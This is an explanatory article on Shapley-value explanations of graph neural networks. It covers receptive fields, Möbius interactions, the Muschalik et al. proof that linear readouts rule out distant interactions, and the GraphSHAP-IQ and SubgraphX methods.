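# Shapley-value explanations of graph neural networks and the receptive-field assumption

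## Graph neural networks, receptive fields and Shapley values

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network whose input is a graph, a set of nodes connected by edges. It computes a vector for each node by repeatedly combining that node's vector with those of its neighbours. Researchers use GNNs to predict properties of molecules, where atoms are the nodes and chemical bonds the edges, and to model water networks and physical systems. It is hard to tell from a trained GNN's weights why it made a particular prediction. Explanation methods try to explain the prediction by scoring how much each node or group of nodes contributed to it. Several base their scores on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it.

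Each layer of a GNN carries information one edge further. In a network with two or three layers, information from distant nodes may be combined only at the end, when the network merges all node vectors into a single output for the graph. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, write that many Shapley-based methods implicitly assume that "interactions outside the receptive fields are negligible", meaning that an explanation can ignore the joint effects of nodes too far apart to exchange messages. They write that this assumption needs careful evaluation when the final steps of the network are non-linear, and cite SubgraphX, GStarX, SAME and the Myerson-Taylor index as examples of methods that make it.

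### Message passing and the receptive field

Muschalik and colleagues took a 30-atom molecule from Mutagenicity, a dataset of compounds labeled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. Their GNN correctly classified the molecule as mutagenic. Chemists associate mutagenicity with certain substructures, such as the NO₂ group (one nitrogen atom with two oxygen atoms), so a good explanation of the prediction should highlight such groups.

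Each atom $i$ starts with a feature vector $x_i$, which typically encodes its chemical element. A GNN with $L$ layers then updates the vectors $L$ times:

$$h_i^{(0)} = x_i, \qquad h_i^{(k)} = \rho^{(k)}\Big(h_i^{(k-1)},\ \psi\big(\{\{\varphi^{(k)}(h_j^{(k-1)}) : j \in \mathcal{N}(i)\}\}\big)\Big), \quad k = 1,\dots,L.$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of neighbours of atom $i$. The function $\varphi$ turns each neighbour's vector into a message, $\psi$ combines the messages regardless of their order, for example by adding them up, and $\rho$ merges the result with the atom's own previous vector. In *GraphSVX*, Duval and Malliaros (2021) call these three operations propagation, aggregation and update. In a graph convolutional network, one of the most common types, a layer takes a weighted sum over the atom and its neighbours, multiplies it by a learned matrix and applies a non-linear function.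 The vector after the last layer, $h_i^{(L)}$, is the atom's embedding.

After one layer an atom's vector depends on its direct neighbours, and after two layers it also depends on their neighbours. The receptive field of node $i$ is the set of nodes within $L$ hops:

$$\mathcal{N}_i^{(L)} = \{\, j : d(i,j) \le L \,\},$$

where $d(i,j)$ is the length of the shortest path between $i$ and $j$. Changing the features of any node outside this set leaves the embedding of $i$ exactly as it was.

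In a two-layer GNN applied to a chain of six atoms, numbered 1 to 6, atoms 1 and 5 are four bonds apart, so neither affects the other's embedding. But both lie in the receptive field of atom 3, whose embedding can therefore depend on the combination of the two. Atoms 1 and 6, at five bonds, are too far apart because no atom has both in its receptive field. In general, with $L$ layers, two nodes share a receptive field if they are at most $2L$ hops apart, and no further. A larger group is too far apart unless a single node has the whole group in its receptive field.

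### From node embeddings to a graph prediction

Some GNNs make a prediction about each node, such as the topic of one paper in a citation network. A prediction of this kind depends only on the embedding of the node in question, so nothing outside its receptive field matters. The molecule classifier has a different task, because mutagenicity is a property of the whole molecule. It needs two further steps to get from 30 embeddings to one answer:

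$$f(X) = \sigma\big(\Psi(\{\{h_1^{(L)}, \dots, h_n^{(L)}\}\})\big).$$

The pooling function $\Psi$ reduces the embeddings to a single vector, usually by taking their sum, their mean or the maximum of each coordinate. The output layer $\sigma$ turns that vector into the final result. For classification, it produces a logit for each class, a score that softmax then converts into a probability. The pooling function and output layer together form the readout, although some papers, including *QGShap* (2025), use that word only for the pooling step.

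A linear readout consists of sum or mean pooling followed by one linear layer, with the logit (or, in regression, the predicted number) as the output. Muschalik and colleagues describe this design as a common choice, and their own algorithm requires it, but it is far from universal. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced SubgraphX, used three-layer molecule classifiers with max pooling, and Duval and Malliaros also used max pooling in their experiments. The maximum is not a linear function, so whether one atom's embedding changes the pooled vector depends on whether another atom anywhere in the molecule has a larger value in the same coordinate.

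### The graph game

To apply the Shapley value, one has to describe the prediction as a cooperative game, which is a function that assigns a number to every group of players. In the graph game the players are the nodes. A coalition $T$ is a set of nodes that keep their true features, while all other nodes receive a fixed baseline vector $b$:

$$\nu(T) = f_{\hat y}(X^{(T)}), \qquad x_i^{(T)} = \begin{cases} x_i & \text{if } i \in T,\\ b & \text{if } i \notin T,\end{cases}$$

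where $\hat y$ is the class that the network predicts for the complete graph. Replacing features in this way is masking. Yuan and colleagues set the features of masked nodes to zero, while Muschalik and colleagues propose the average of each feature over the graph.

Masking leaves the edges in place. A GNN trained on molecules performs poorly on isolated fragments, and Yuan and colleagues keep the structure because graphs are very sensitive to structural changes. A masked atom therefore still passes messages between its neighbours, and its embedding still enters the pooling step. For node predictions, Duval and Malliaros instead cut an excluded node's edges, then restore a shortest path wherever a distant node would otherwise lose its connection to the target.

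The Shapley values also depend on which output of the network is used as the value of a coalition. Muschalik and colleagues use the logit of the predicted class, whereas Yuan and colleagues use its probability. The same network and molecule can therefore define several games with different Shapley values, even when these are computed exactly.

### The Shapley value

Suppose the nodes of a graph join the coalition one at a time in a random order. Each node changes the output by some amount when it joins, and its Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders:

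$$\phi(i) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[\nu(T \cup \{i\}) - \nu(T)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ nodes, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $T$ come before $i$.

The economist Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 that only this rule satisfies a short list of axioms, which machine learning papers usually give as four. Efficiency requires the values of all players to add up to $\nu(N) - \nu(\emptyset)$, the difference between the output for the full graph and the output with every node masked. Symmetry requires two players that make the same difference to every coalition to receive the same value. Under the dummy axiom, a player that never changes the output receives zero. Linearity means that if one game is a weighted sum of two others, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs.

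In node prediction, the dummy axiom justifies ignoring distant nodes. Duval and Malliaros point out that only nodes within $L$ hops of the target can influence its prediction, so every other node has a Shapley value of exactly zero and their method can discard it. This argument fails for graph prediction, because every node influences at least its own embedding and every embedding goes into the readout, so distance alone does not make a node a dummy. Duval and Malliaros therefore compute scores over all nodes for graph classification. A shortcut for graph prediction has to be justified by how nodes act together instead.

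### Möbius interactions

The Möbius interaction of a set of nodes $S$ measures what the nodes produce only jointly, after subtracting everything that smaller subsets already account for:

$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,\nu(T).$$

For a single node this is $\nu(\{i\}) - \nu(\emptyset)$, the effect of unmasking that node alone. For a pair it is $\nu(\{i,j\}) - \nu(\{i\}) - \nu(\{j\}) + \nu(\emptyset)$, which is zero when the two effects add up, positive when the pair contributes more together than its nodes do separately, and negative when their contributions overlap. The interactions recover the game exactly, since $\nu(T)$ equals the sum of $m(S)$ over all $S \subseteq T$. An interaction outside the receptive fields is a non-zero $m(S)$ for a set $S$ that no single receptive field contains.

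Möbius interactions and Shapley values are connected by a simple identity:

$$\phi(i) = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{m(S)}{|S|}.$$

The reason is clear if the nodes again join in a random order. When node $i$ joins a coalition $T$, the output changes by the sum of $m(S)$ over all sets $S$ that consist of $i$ and members of $T$. The amount $m(S)$ therefore goes to whichever member of $S$ joins last. All members are equally likely to be last, so on average each receives an equal share.

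This identity also gives the error caused by ignoring an interaction. If a method treats $m(S)$ as zero when it is not, the score of every node in $S$ is wrong by $m(S)/|S|$, and the scores of other nodes are unaffected. Each node's error is half the interaction's value in a group of two nodes and a sixth in a group of six. Ignoring one larger group therefore causes a smaller error per node, but there are many more large groups. A node can belong to many neglected groups, and the resulting errors may add up or cancel out.

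A game with two players is small enough to work through by hand. In this example, the players A and B are two NO₂ groups at opposite ends of a molecule, and the logit takes the following invented values.

| Unmasked players | Output $\nu$ | Möbius interaction $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| A and B | 5 | 5 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 2 |

If A joins first, it adds 1 and B then adds 4. If B joins first, it adds 2 and A then adds 3. The Shapley value of A is therefore the average of 1 and 3, which is 2, and the Shapley value of B is the average of 4 and 2, which is 3. The identity gives the same values, $1 + 2/2 = 2$ for A and $2 + 2/2 = 3$ for B. They sum to 5, as efficiency requires. Suppose instead that a method keeps B masked whenever it scores A, because it assumes B is too far away to matter. A then gets a value of 1. Scoring B the same way gives it a value of 2,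 so 2 of the 5 units of output are assigned to neither.

Ignoring the interaction can also overstate the groups' contributions. If either group is enough to make the molecule mutagenic, the output might be 1 for A alone, for B alone and for both together. The interaction is then −1, and each group has a Shapley value of one half. Ignoring the interaction would give each group a value of 1, for a total of twice the actual output.

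### Why methods take shortcuts

The Shapley formula uses the network's output for every coalition, and a graph with $n$ nodes has $2^n$ coalitions. The 30-atom molecule therefore requires $2^{30}$, or about $10^9$, runs of the network. At a thousand runs per second, explaining this one prediction would take about twelve days. A graph of 100 nodes would require more than $10^{30}$ runs, which no computer can carry out.

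Coalitions can instead be sampled at random, but *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) reports that sampling-based methods need thousands of runs per explanation and that their estimates become much noisier for interactions among several nodes. SubgraphX also needs a Shapley value for each of the many candidate subgraphs it searches. Yuan and colleagues tried a version that enumerated all coalitions of nearby nodes instead of sampling them, and it took more than ten hours per molecule on molecules averaging about 25 atoms.

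Using the graph's structure can greatly reduce the computation needed. With a linear readout, interactions outside the receptive fields are provably zero. Muschalik and colleagues use this to compute exact values for the 30-atom molecule with 7,693 model runs, about 140,000 times fewer than full enumeration. The four methods they criticise also rely on the graph. SubgraphX and SAME score a subgraph from its neighbourhood, while GStarX and the Myerson-Taylor index credit joint effects only to connected nodes.

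### Fidelity and sparsity

Exact Shapley values are rarely available for comparison, so papers in this field mostly judge explanations by their effect on the prediction. Fidelity is the drop in the predicted probability when one masks the nodes that an explanation names. Yuan and colleagues average it over $M$ test graphs:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{g=1}^{M}\big[p(G_g) - p(G_g \text{ with } S_g \text{ masked})\big], \qquad \text{Sparsity} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{g=1}^{M}\Big(1 - \frac{|S_g|}{n_g}\Big),$$

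where $S_g$ is the set of nodes in the explanation of graph $G_g$, $n_g$ is the number of nodes in that graph and $p$ is the probability of the originally predicted class. Suppose that an explanation names 6 of the 30 atoms and that masking them lowers the probability of "mutagenic" from 0.95 to 0.30. Its fidelity is 0.65 and its sparsity is 0.8.

Many papers add the opposite test, which keeps only the nodes in the explanation and masks the rest. Here, a small drop is a good sign. In the terms of *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022), the first test measures whether the explanation is necessary for the prediction, and the second whether it is sufficient.

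An explanation can score higher on fidelity just by including more nodes. *FlowX* (2022) therefore compares methods at similar levels of sparsity, and *GStarX* (2022) multiplies fidelity by the share of nodes left out of the explanation. Equal sparsity does not make fidelity scores fully comparable, because removing a fifth of the nodes may ruin one graph and barely affect another. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) raises this problem against comparing fidelity across data points. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* treats designing a sound fidelity measure as a main challenge.

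Fidelity has a more specific weakness for studying distant interactions, because it tests which nodes a method selects but not the scores it assigns them. In the first two-player game, masking A lowers the output from 5 to 2, a drop of 3, although the Shapley value of A is 2. The drop is larger because it includes the whole interaction between A and B, whereas the Shapley value includes only A's half. A method that ignored the interaction would score A at 1 and B at 2, which is still the correct ranking. It would therefore select B as the single most important group and achieve the same fidelity as an exact method, even though both scores are wrong.

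## When interactions provably stay inside the receptive fields

Muschalik and colleagues prove that a GNN with a linear readout has no interactions outside the receptive fields for an explanation method to miss. This holds for any depth and any weights.

### The assumption as an equation

Written out, the assumption is

$$m(S) = 0 \quad \text{whenever no node } k \text{ satisfies } S \subseteq \mathcal{N}_k^{(L)}.$$

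The sets that do lie within a single receptive field form the collection

$$\mathcal{I} = \bigcup_{k \in N} \mathcal{P}\big(\mathcal{N}_k^{(L)}\big),$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ stands for all subsets of a set. Only these permitted sets may have a non-zero Möbius interaction.

In the chain of six atoms with a two-layer GNN, the receptive field of atom 3 is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and that of atom 4 is {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. The fields of the other four atoms lie inside these two. Of the chain's 64 subsets, 48 are permitted, and the other 16 are those that contain both atom 1 and atom 6.

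Checking pairs of nodes is not always enough to tell whether a larger set can interact. In a one-layer GNN on a ring of six carbon atoms, each atom's receptive field consists of itself and its two neighbours. Any two of atoms 1, 3 and 5 share a neighbour, so each pair can have a nonzero interaction. But no atom has all three in its receptive field, so their three-way interaction must be zero.

It would be harder to rely on a weaker condition that only requires these interactions to be small. An atom in a 30-atom molecule belongs to $2^{29}$ sets, more than 500 million, so even tiny errors could add up. The proof for linear readouts avoids this problem because the interactions are exactly zero.

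### Interactions within a single embedding

The proof starts with individual nodes. For each node $i$, Muschalik and colleagues define a node game $\nu_i(T)$, whose value is the embedding of $i$ when only the nodes in $T$ keep their features. This value is a vector, but Möbius interactions are defined the same way for vectors as for numbers.

Their Theorem 3.3 is that masking outside the receptive field makes no difference to this embedding:

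$$\nu_i(T) = \nu_i\big(T \cap \mathcal{N}_i^{(L)}\big) \quad \text{for every } T \subseteq N.$$

The proof is by induction on the number of layers. With one layer, the embedding of $i$ depends only on the features of $i$ and its neighbours, so the claim is true. Suppose it is true for networks with $L-1$ layers. The next layer combines the vector of $i$ with those of its neighbours, and each vector depends only on nodes within $L-1$ hops of its own node. Any node within $L-1$ hops of a neighbour is within $L$ hops of $i$, so the claim is also true for $L$ layers. The functions inside the layers can be arbitrarily non-linear.

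Lemma 3.5 turns this into a result about interactions. If a set $S$ is not contained in the receptive field of $i$, then its interaction in the node game, $m_i(S)$, is zero. To see why, split $S$ into the part inside the receptive field, $S^+$, and the part outside it, $S^-$. Every subset of $S$ consists of some $A \subseteq S^+$ and some $B \subseteq S^-$, and by Theorem 3.3 the embedding depends only on $A$. The Möbius formula therefore becomes

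$$m_i(S) = \sum_{A \subseteq S^+} (-1)^{|S|-|A|}\,\nu_i(A) \sum_{B \subseteq S^-} (-1)^{|B|}.$$

The inner sum adds 1 for every subset of $S^-$ with an even number of nodes and subtracts 1 for every subset with an odd number. A non-empty set has equally many of each, so the sum is zero. The binomial theorem gives the same result:

$$\sum_{B \subseteq S^-} (-1)^{|B|} = \sum_{b=0}^{|S^-|} \binom{|S^-|}{b} (-1)^b = (1-1)^{|S^-|} = 0.$$

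The embedding of atom 3 in the six-atom chain is a small example. Atom 6 is three bonds away, outside the receptive field, so unmasking it has no effect on this embedding. For the pair of atoms 1 and 6, the formula gives

$$m_3(\{1,6\}) = \nu_3(\{1,6\}) - \nu_3(\{1\}) - \nu_3(\{6\}) + \nu_3(\emptyset).$$

The first two terms are equal and cancel, and so do the last two.

### Where the proof uses linearity

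The results so far hold for any readout. Muschalik and colleagues state Lemma 3.5 under their linearity assumption, but their proof does not use the assumption. The node embeddings of every message-passing GNN therefore have no distant interactions, even if the readout is deep and non-linear. Such interactions can arise only when the network combines the embeddings.

Proposition 3.6 deals with this last stage, and it is the step that needs linearity. With sum pooling followed by one linear layer, the logit of the predicted class is

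$$\nu(T) = c + \sum_{i \in N} w^\top \nu_i(T),$$

where $w$ contains the output layer's weights for that class and $c$ is a constant. For mean pooling, one divides the sum by $n$. The graph game is then a weighted sum of the node games plus a constant. A Möbius interaction is itself a weighted sum of game values, so one can take the interactions of each node game separately and add them up:

$$m(S) = \sum_{i \in N} w^\top m_i(S) \quad \text{for every non-empty } S.$$

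The constant cancels because it appears in the Möbius formula equally often with a plus and a minus sign. If no receptive field contains $S$, every term on the right is zero by Lemma 3.5, so $m(S) = 0$.

A non-linear readout can break this equation. For example, it could multiply a number from the embedding at one end of a molecule by a number from the embedding at the other, creating a joint effect that neither embedding contains. Linearity is sufficient to rule out distant interactions, but it may not be necessary. Muschalik and colleagues leave it to future research to find non-linear readouts that also keep these interactions at zero.

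The result also limits what a network with few layers can compute. Opposite atoms in benzene's six-carbon ring are three bonds apart, so no atom in a two-layer GNN has the whole ring in its receptive field. With a linear readout, the ring's six-way interaction is therefore zero regardless of training. With three layers, it can be nonzero. Muschalik and colleagues explained a 21-atom molecule that contains benzene and found that the ring's six-way interaction was the largest positive interaction.

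A network can still detect benzene well without this interaction. On a dataset of 12,000 molecules labeled by whether they contain a benzene ring, one of their two-layer networks reached 90.5% accuracy, compared with 90.8% for the three-layer version. The two-layer network must have relied on smaller combinations of atoms.

### Node prediction needs no linear readout

For predictions about a single node, Theorem 3.3 is enough by itself. The output for a target node $v$ is a function of its embedding, $\nu(T) = g(\nu_v(T))$. Even if $g$ contains several non-linear layers and a softmax, the output stays the same whenever the embedding does. Nodes more than $L$ hops from the target are therefore dummy players, and removing dummy players from a game does not change the other players' Shapley values. An $L$-hop truncation, which keeps only the nodes within $L$ hops as players and permanently masks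 all others, thus gives the exact Shapley values.

Duval and Malliaros's GraphSVX combines this shortcut with several others. It treats both the other nodes and the target's own features as players, so a graph with $N$ nodes and $F$ features has $2^{N+F-1}$ coalitions. It discards nodes beyond $L$ hops, leaving $D$ nodes, and features whose values are close to the dataset average, leaving $B$ features. It then varies the nodes and the features separately, reducing the number of coalitions from $2^{B+D}$ to $2^B + 2^D$. Finally, it evaluates a sample of these and fits a weighted linear regression, whose coefficients estimate the Shapley values. Only the removal of distant nodes follows from the dummy axiom, while the other shortcuts are approximations.

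Even this removal is not quite exact in GraphSVX, which excludes nodes by cutting their edges. A graph convolutional network scales each message according to how many edges the sender and the receiver have. Cutting off a node $L+1$ hops from the target leaves a node at $L$ hops with fewer edges, which can slightly change the prediction. Masking features while leaving the edges in place avoids the problem.

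The same truncation gives wrong values for graph predictions, even with a linear readout. In the six-atom chain, a two-hop truncation around atom 1 keeps atoms 1, 2 and 3 as players. But atoms 1 and 5 can interact through the embedding of atom 3. The Shapley value of atom 1 should include half of that interaction, and the truncation leaves it out. In general, the truncation covers only $L$ of the $2L$ hops over which two nodes can interact.

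Muschalik and colleagues examine this using L-Shapley, an older method by Jianbo Chen and colleagues that computes Shapley values from the nodes within a chosen number of hops. They prove that L-Shapley is exact for a single node embedding if the chosen distance is $L$. For graph predictions, they report that it performed poorly and write that it becomes exact only when it includes every node. That condition is too strict for a linear readout, where a distance of $2L$ is always enough because every permitted set that contains a given node lies within $2L$ hops of it. In a small molecule, though, $2L$ hops may cover most of the atoms, and the number of coalitions doubles with each atom included.

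### Computing exact values with GraphSHAP-IQ

A cheaper approach is to compute the permitted interactions directly. Muschalik and colleagues do this with an algorithm called GraphSHAP-IQ, which has four steps:

1. Find the receptive field of every node and list all subsets of these fields, counting each subset once. This gives the collection $\mathcal{I}$.
2. For each set in $\mathcal{I}$, mask all other nodes and run the network.
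3. Calculate the Möbius interaction of each set in $\mathcal{I}$ from these outputs.
4. Convert the interactions into Shapley values with $\phi(i) = \sum_{S \ni i} m(S)/|S|$.

The third step requires no further runs of the network, because the interaction of a set depends on the outputs for its subsets, and every subset of a permitted set is also permitted. The fourth step can also use the same Möbius interactions to compute Shapley interactions, which are scores for pairs or larger groups of nodes.

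For the six-atom chain, the algorithm needs 48 runs instead of 64, which barely justifies using it. The saving grows with longer chains because each added atom doubles the number of coalitions but adds only 16 permitted sets. A chain of 30 atoms needs 432 runs instead of about a billion.

Real molecules have branches and rings, so their receptive fields contain more atoms. This is why the 30-atom molecule from Mutagenicity needed 7,693 runs with a two-layer graph convolutional network. In the exact interactions, the nitrogen atoms in the NO₂ groups contributed less by themselves than the combinations of atoms within each group did.

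Interactions can clarify Shapley values in other cases. Pyridine is a ring like benzene, except that a nitrogen atom replaces one of the six carbons. A network trained to detect benzene correctly rejected pyridine, and the Shapley values highlighted the nitrogen. Muschalik and colleagues found that the nitrogen had no effect when it was the only unmasked atom. Its Shapley value came entirely from its combinations with other atoms.

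### How the cost grows

Theorem 3.7 gives the number of runs as $|\mathcal{I}|$, the number of permitted sets, and bounds it as follows:

$$|\mathcal{I}| \;\le\; \sum_{i \in N} 2^{|\mathcal{N}_i^{(L)}|} \;\le\; n \cdot 2^{n_{\max}} \;\le\; n \cdot 2^{(d^{L+1}-1)/(d-1)}.$$

Here $n_{\max}$ is the size of the largest receptive field and $d$, which must be at least 2, is the largest number of neighbours of any node. The first inequality comes from counting the subsets of each receptive field separately, even where the fields overlap. The last one holds because a node has at most $d$ neighbours, $d^2$ nodes at two hops, and so on, up to $d^L$ at $L$ hops.

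For receptive fields of a given size, the number of model runs grows at most in proportion to the number of nodes, but it grows exponentially with the size of the fields. Muschalik and colleagues call the final bound very rough, and it is for molecules. With up to four neighbours per atom and two layers, a receptive field could contain 21 atoms. The bound for a 30-atom molecule is then about 63 million runs, some 8,000 times the number that the Mutagenicity example needed.

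They also counted the permitted sets for the graphs in eight datasets. The table gives roughly how many times fewer runs GraphSHAP-IQ needs than full enumeration. On each dataset they trained a graph convolutional network, a graph isomorphism network and a graph attention network, each with one, two and three layers. The last column gives the range of test accuracies across these nine networks.

| Dataset | Average nodes | Reduction, 1 layer | Reduction, 2 layers | Reduction, 3 layers | Accuracy (%) |
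|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene | 20.6 | 10⁴ | 10³ | 10² | 83.1–90.8 |
| Fluoride Carbonyl | 21.4 | 10⁴ | 10³ | 10² | 82.2–87.2 |
| Alkane Carbonyl | 21.4 | 10⁴ | 10³ | 10² | 96.3–99.1 |
| Mutagenicity | 30.3 | 10⁵ | 10⁴ | 10² | 72.6–80.7 |
| ENZYMES | 32.6 | 10⁶ | 10⁴ | 10³ | 32.5–39.2 |
| BZR | 35.8 | 10⁸ | 10⁶ | 10⁴ | 86.4–90.2 |
| PROTEINS | 39.1 | 10⁵ | 10³ | 10² | 60.5–79.8 |
| COX2 | 41.2 | 10⁹ | 10⁸ | 10⁶ | 81.9–87.2 |

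The savings shrink with every layer because the receptive fields expand. The savings are largest for BZR and COX2, whose graphs have the fewest edges relative to their size. The graphs in PROTEINS are nearly as large as those in COX2 but much more densely connected, and the saving with three layers is 10,000 times smaller.

Even a large reduction can leave many runs to compute. A graph of 41 nodes has about $2 \times 10^{12}$ coalitions, so a millionfold reduction still leaves around two million runs. For networks with one or two layers, though, many graphs with more than 100 nodes needed fewer than 100,000 runs. For graphs with a receptive field of more than 23 nodes, Muschalik and colleagues used the first upper bound instead of an exact count, so the true reduction there may be larger.

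When the exact calculation requires too much computation, GraphSHAP-IQ can limit the size of the sets whose interactions it computes individually. It then assigns the rest of the output to the receptive fields that exceed the limit, so the scores still add up to the prediction. Muschalik and colleagues compared this version with sampling methods that had the same number of runs, measuring error against exact values. The limited version had lower error where most interactions involved small groups of nodes.

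The theorem can also help sampling methods estimate interactions. They can set the score of any pair outside the receptive fields to zero, which substantially improved the estimates of most methods in the comparison. The theorem does not help them estimate ordinary Shapley values, because a single node always lies in its own receptive field, so there is no score to set to zero.

### How much linear readouts cover

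All of these results require a linear readout, a restriction that Muschalik and colleagues state in their abstract. They argue that it is a minor limitation in practice, because linear pooling with a linear output layer "is the norm in GNN benchmark evaluations" and more elaborate pooling does not always improve performance. They recommend that researchers test for each task whether a deeper output layer is worthwhile.

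Their networks for the eight datasets join each node's vectors from all layers, sum the results over the graph and apply one linear layer. The proof covers this design because the vectors from earlier layers have smaller receptive fields. They describe the accuracies as comparable to published benchmarks. Adding layers did not consistently improve accuracy. On Mutagenicity, the graph convolutional network reached 77.8% with one layer, 80.7% with two and 80.3% with three. Further tests with up to six layers on three of the datasets gave mixed results.

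These accuracies show that networks with linear readouts can work well, but they are weak evidence that non-linear readouts offer no advantage. Muschalik and colleagues trained a matching network with a non-linear readout only for Mutagenicity, where it performed about as well. They also tested on only a tenth of each dataset, so several test sets are small. The COX2 test set has about 47 graphs, so classifying one more correctly raises accuracy by two percentage points. On PROTEINS, the graph attention network scored 60.5% with two layers and 79.8% with three. Differences this large would make a modest benefit from a different readout hard to detect.

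The benchmark that Muschalik and colleagues cite gives little support to their claim that linear readouts are the norm. *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (Errica, Podda and colleagues, 2019) compares five GNN architectures on nine datasets. At least three of the five don't fit the linear-readout assumption. Errica and colleagues chose max pooling for GraphSAGE, DGCNN sorts the nodes before it combines them, and DiffPool learns how to merge nodes into groups. Even the simple baseline that they used for most of the chemical datasets, which ignores chemical bonds, adds up the atoms' features and then applies a non-linear layer.

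For the output layer, Muschalik and colleagues cite *Design Space for Graph Neural Networks* (You, Ying and Leskovec, 2020), which defines 315,000 possible GNN designs and studies them on 32 tasks. The designs have one, two or three layers after message passing. The study's computing budget is based on a network with one such layer, which suggests that this is an ordinary choice. But You, Ying and Leskovec included the deeper versions because earlier studies had found that extra layers sometimes help. Also, 18 of the 32 tasks involve predictions about nodes rather than whole graphs. The study therefore fits the advice to test deeper output layers for each task, but it does not establish that most graph classifiers have a linear readout.

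Developers who want exact explanations can choose a linear readout before training, but anyone explaining an existing network has to work with the readout it already has. The proof does not apply, for example, to the max-pooling classifiers on which Yuan and colleagues tested SubgraphX. Even with sum pooling, the proof would not have covered the probabilities they explained, because softmax is non-linear.

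## SubgraphX and SAME: scoring a subgraph from its L-hop neighbourhood

SubgraphX explains a prediction by identifying the connected subgraph that contributed most to it, such as an NO₂ group or a carbon ring in a mutagenic molecule. Yuan and colleagues restrict explanations to connected subgraphs because scattered nodes are hard to interpret. The method searches for candidate subgraphs and scores each one with a Shapley value. Scoring many candidates takes a lot of computation, so SubgraphX considers only the nodes within $L$ hops of each one. SAME, a later method, searches differently but scores subgraphs in the same way. For graph predictions, leaving out the nodes beyond $L$ hops can give wrong scores even when the readout is linear.

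### How SubgraphX searches

Even a small molecule can have too many connected subgraphs to score them all. SubgraphX explores them with Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on the branches that have given good results so far. The root of the search tree is the whole input graph, and each branch removes one node together with its edges. If this disconnects the graph, SubgraphX keeps only the largest connected piece. A path down the tree ends when the subgraph is small enough to serve as an explanation.

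At each step, the search moves to the smaller subgraph $a$ with the highest value of

$$\bar w_a + \lambda\, s_a\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b c_b}}{1 + c_a}.$$

Here $s_a$ is the Shapley score of subgraph $a$, $c_a$ is the number of times the search has chosen it at this step, and $\bar w_a$ is the average score of the final subgraphs it led to. The sum runs over all the alternatives $b$ at the same step. The second term favours subgraphs with a high score but few visits, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. When a path ends, SubgraphX uses the score of the final subgraph to update the averages along the path. Yuan and colleagues repeated this 20 times for each graph and took the final subgraph with the highest score.

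They also limited each step to 12 possible removals, starting with the nodes that have either the fewest or the most neighbours. They compared the two options on 50 molecules from BBBP, a dataset about which compounds cross the blood–brain barrier. Removing nodes with few neighbours first gave a fidelity of 0.66 and took 107 seconds on average, while removing well-connected nodes first gave 0.61 and took 22 seconds. A well-connected node often links parts of a molecule, so removing it can discard a large part of the molecule at once.

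### How SubgraphX scores a candidate

SubgraphX treats the whole candidate as one player and every other node as a separate player. If the candidate has the node set $H$, there are $p = n - |H| + 1$ players, and its Shapley value is

$$\phi(H) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus H} \frac{|T|!\,(p-|T|-1)!}{p!}\,\Delta_H(T), \qquad \Delta_H(T) = \nu(T \cup H) - \nu(T).$$

The term $\Delta_H(T)$ is the change in predicted probability when all nodes of $H$ join the coalition $T$ together. In a 25-atom molecule, a candidate of 6 atoms counts as one player alongside the 19 other atoms, so it could join $2^{19}$, about half a million, coalitions.

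To reduce this number, Yuan and colleagues use the fact that a GNN with $L$ layers passes information over at most $L$ hops. They conclude that a subgraph "mostly interacts with the neighbors within L-hops". If $R$ is the set of nodes outside $H$ that lie within $L$ hops of it, the truncated score is

$$\phi_L(H) = \sum_{T \subseteq R} \frac{|T|!\,(|R|-|T|)!}{(|R|+1)!}\,\Delta_H(T).$$

All nodes outside $H$ and $R$ have zero features in every coalition. This is the $L$-hop truncation.

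The neighbourhood can still contain too many nodes for an exact calculation, so SubgraphX samples $q$ coalitions $T_1, \dots, T_q$ from $R$ and averages the results:

$$\hat\phi_L(H) = \frac{1}{q} \sum_{t=1}^{q} \big[\nu(T_t \cup H) - \nu(T_t)\big].$$

This average estimates the truncated Shapley value only if coalitions are sampled with the probabilities in the previous formula. A simple way to do this is to put the players in a random order and take those that come before $H$. Choosing every subset of $R$ with equal probability would instead estimate the Banzhaf value, another game-theoretic measure.

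Yuan and colleagues used 100 samples for each score. Each sample requires two runs of the network, so scoring 12 candidates at one step of the search takes 2,400 runs. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the standard error of a score with 100 independent samples is at most 0.1. More samples would reduce this error, but the average would still converge to the truncated value $\phi_L(H)$ instead of the full Shapley value $\phi(H)$.

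### How well SubgraphX performs

Yuan and colleagues tested SubgraphX on five datasets. MUTAG and BBBP contain molecules, and Graph-SST2 contains sentences expressing positive or negative opinions, with words as nodes. BA-2Motifs contains artificial graphs, each with either a house-shaped group of five nodes or a five-node ring attached. BA-Shape is a single artificial graph where the network must classify each node by its position inside or outside such a house.

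The SubgraphX paper compared its method with GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, which select important edges, and with a variant that used the same tree search but scored each subgraph by the network's prediction for that subgraph alone. At similar levels of sparsity, SubgraphX had the highest fidelity in five of six experiments and was slightly behind PGExplainer in the sixth, on BA-Shape.

On the 50 BBBP molecules, SubgraphX had a fidelity of 0.55, about three times that of GNNExplainer (0.19) and PGExplainer (0.18). A version without the truncation had a similar fidelity of 0.53. SubgraphX took 78 seconds per molecule, compared with 16 seconds for GNNExplainer. PGExplainer took 0.02 seconds, after 362 seconds of training.

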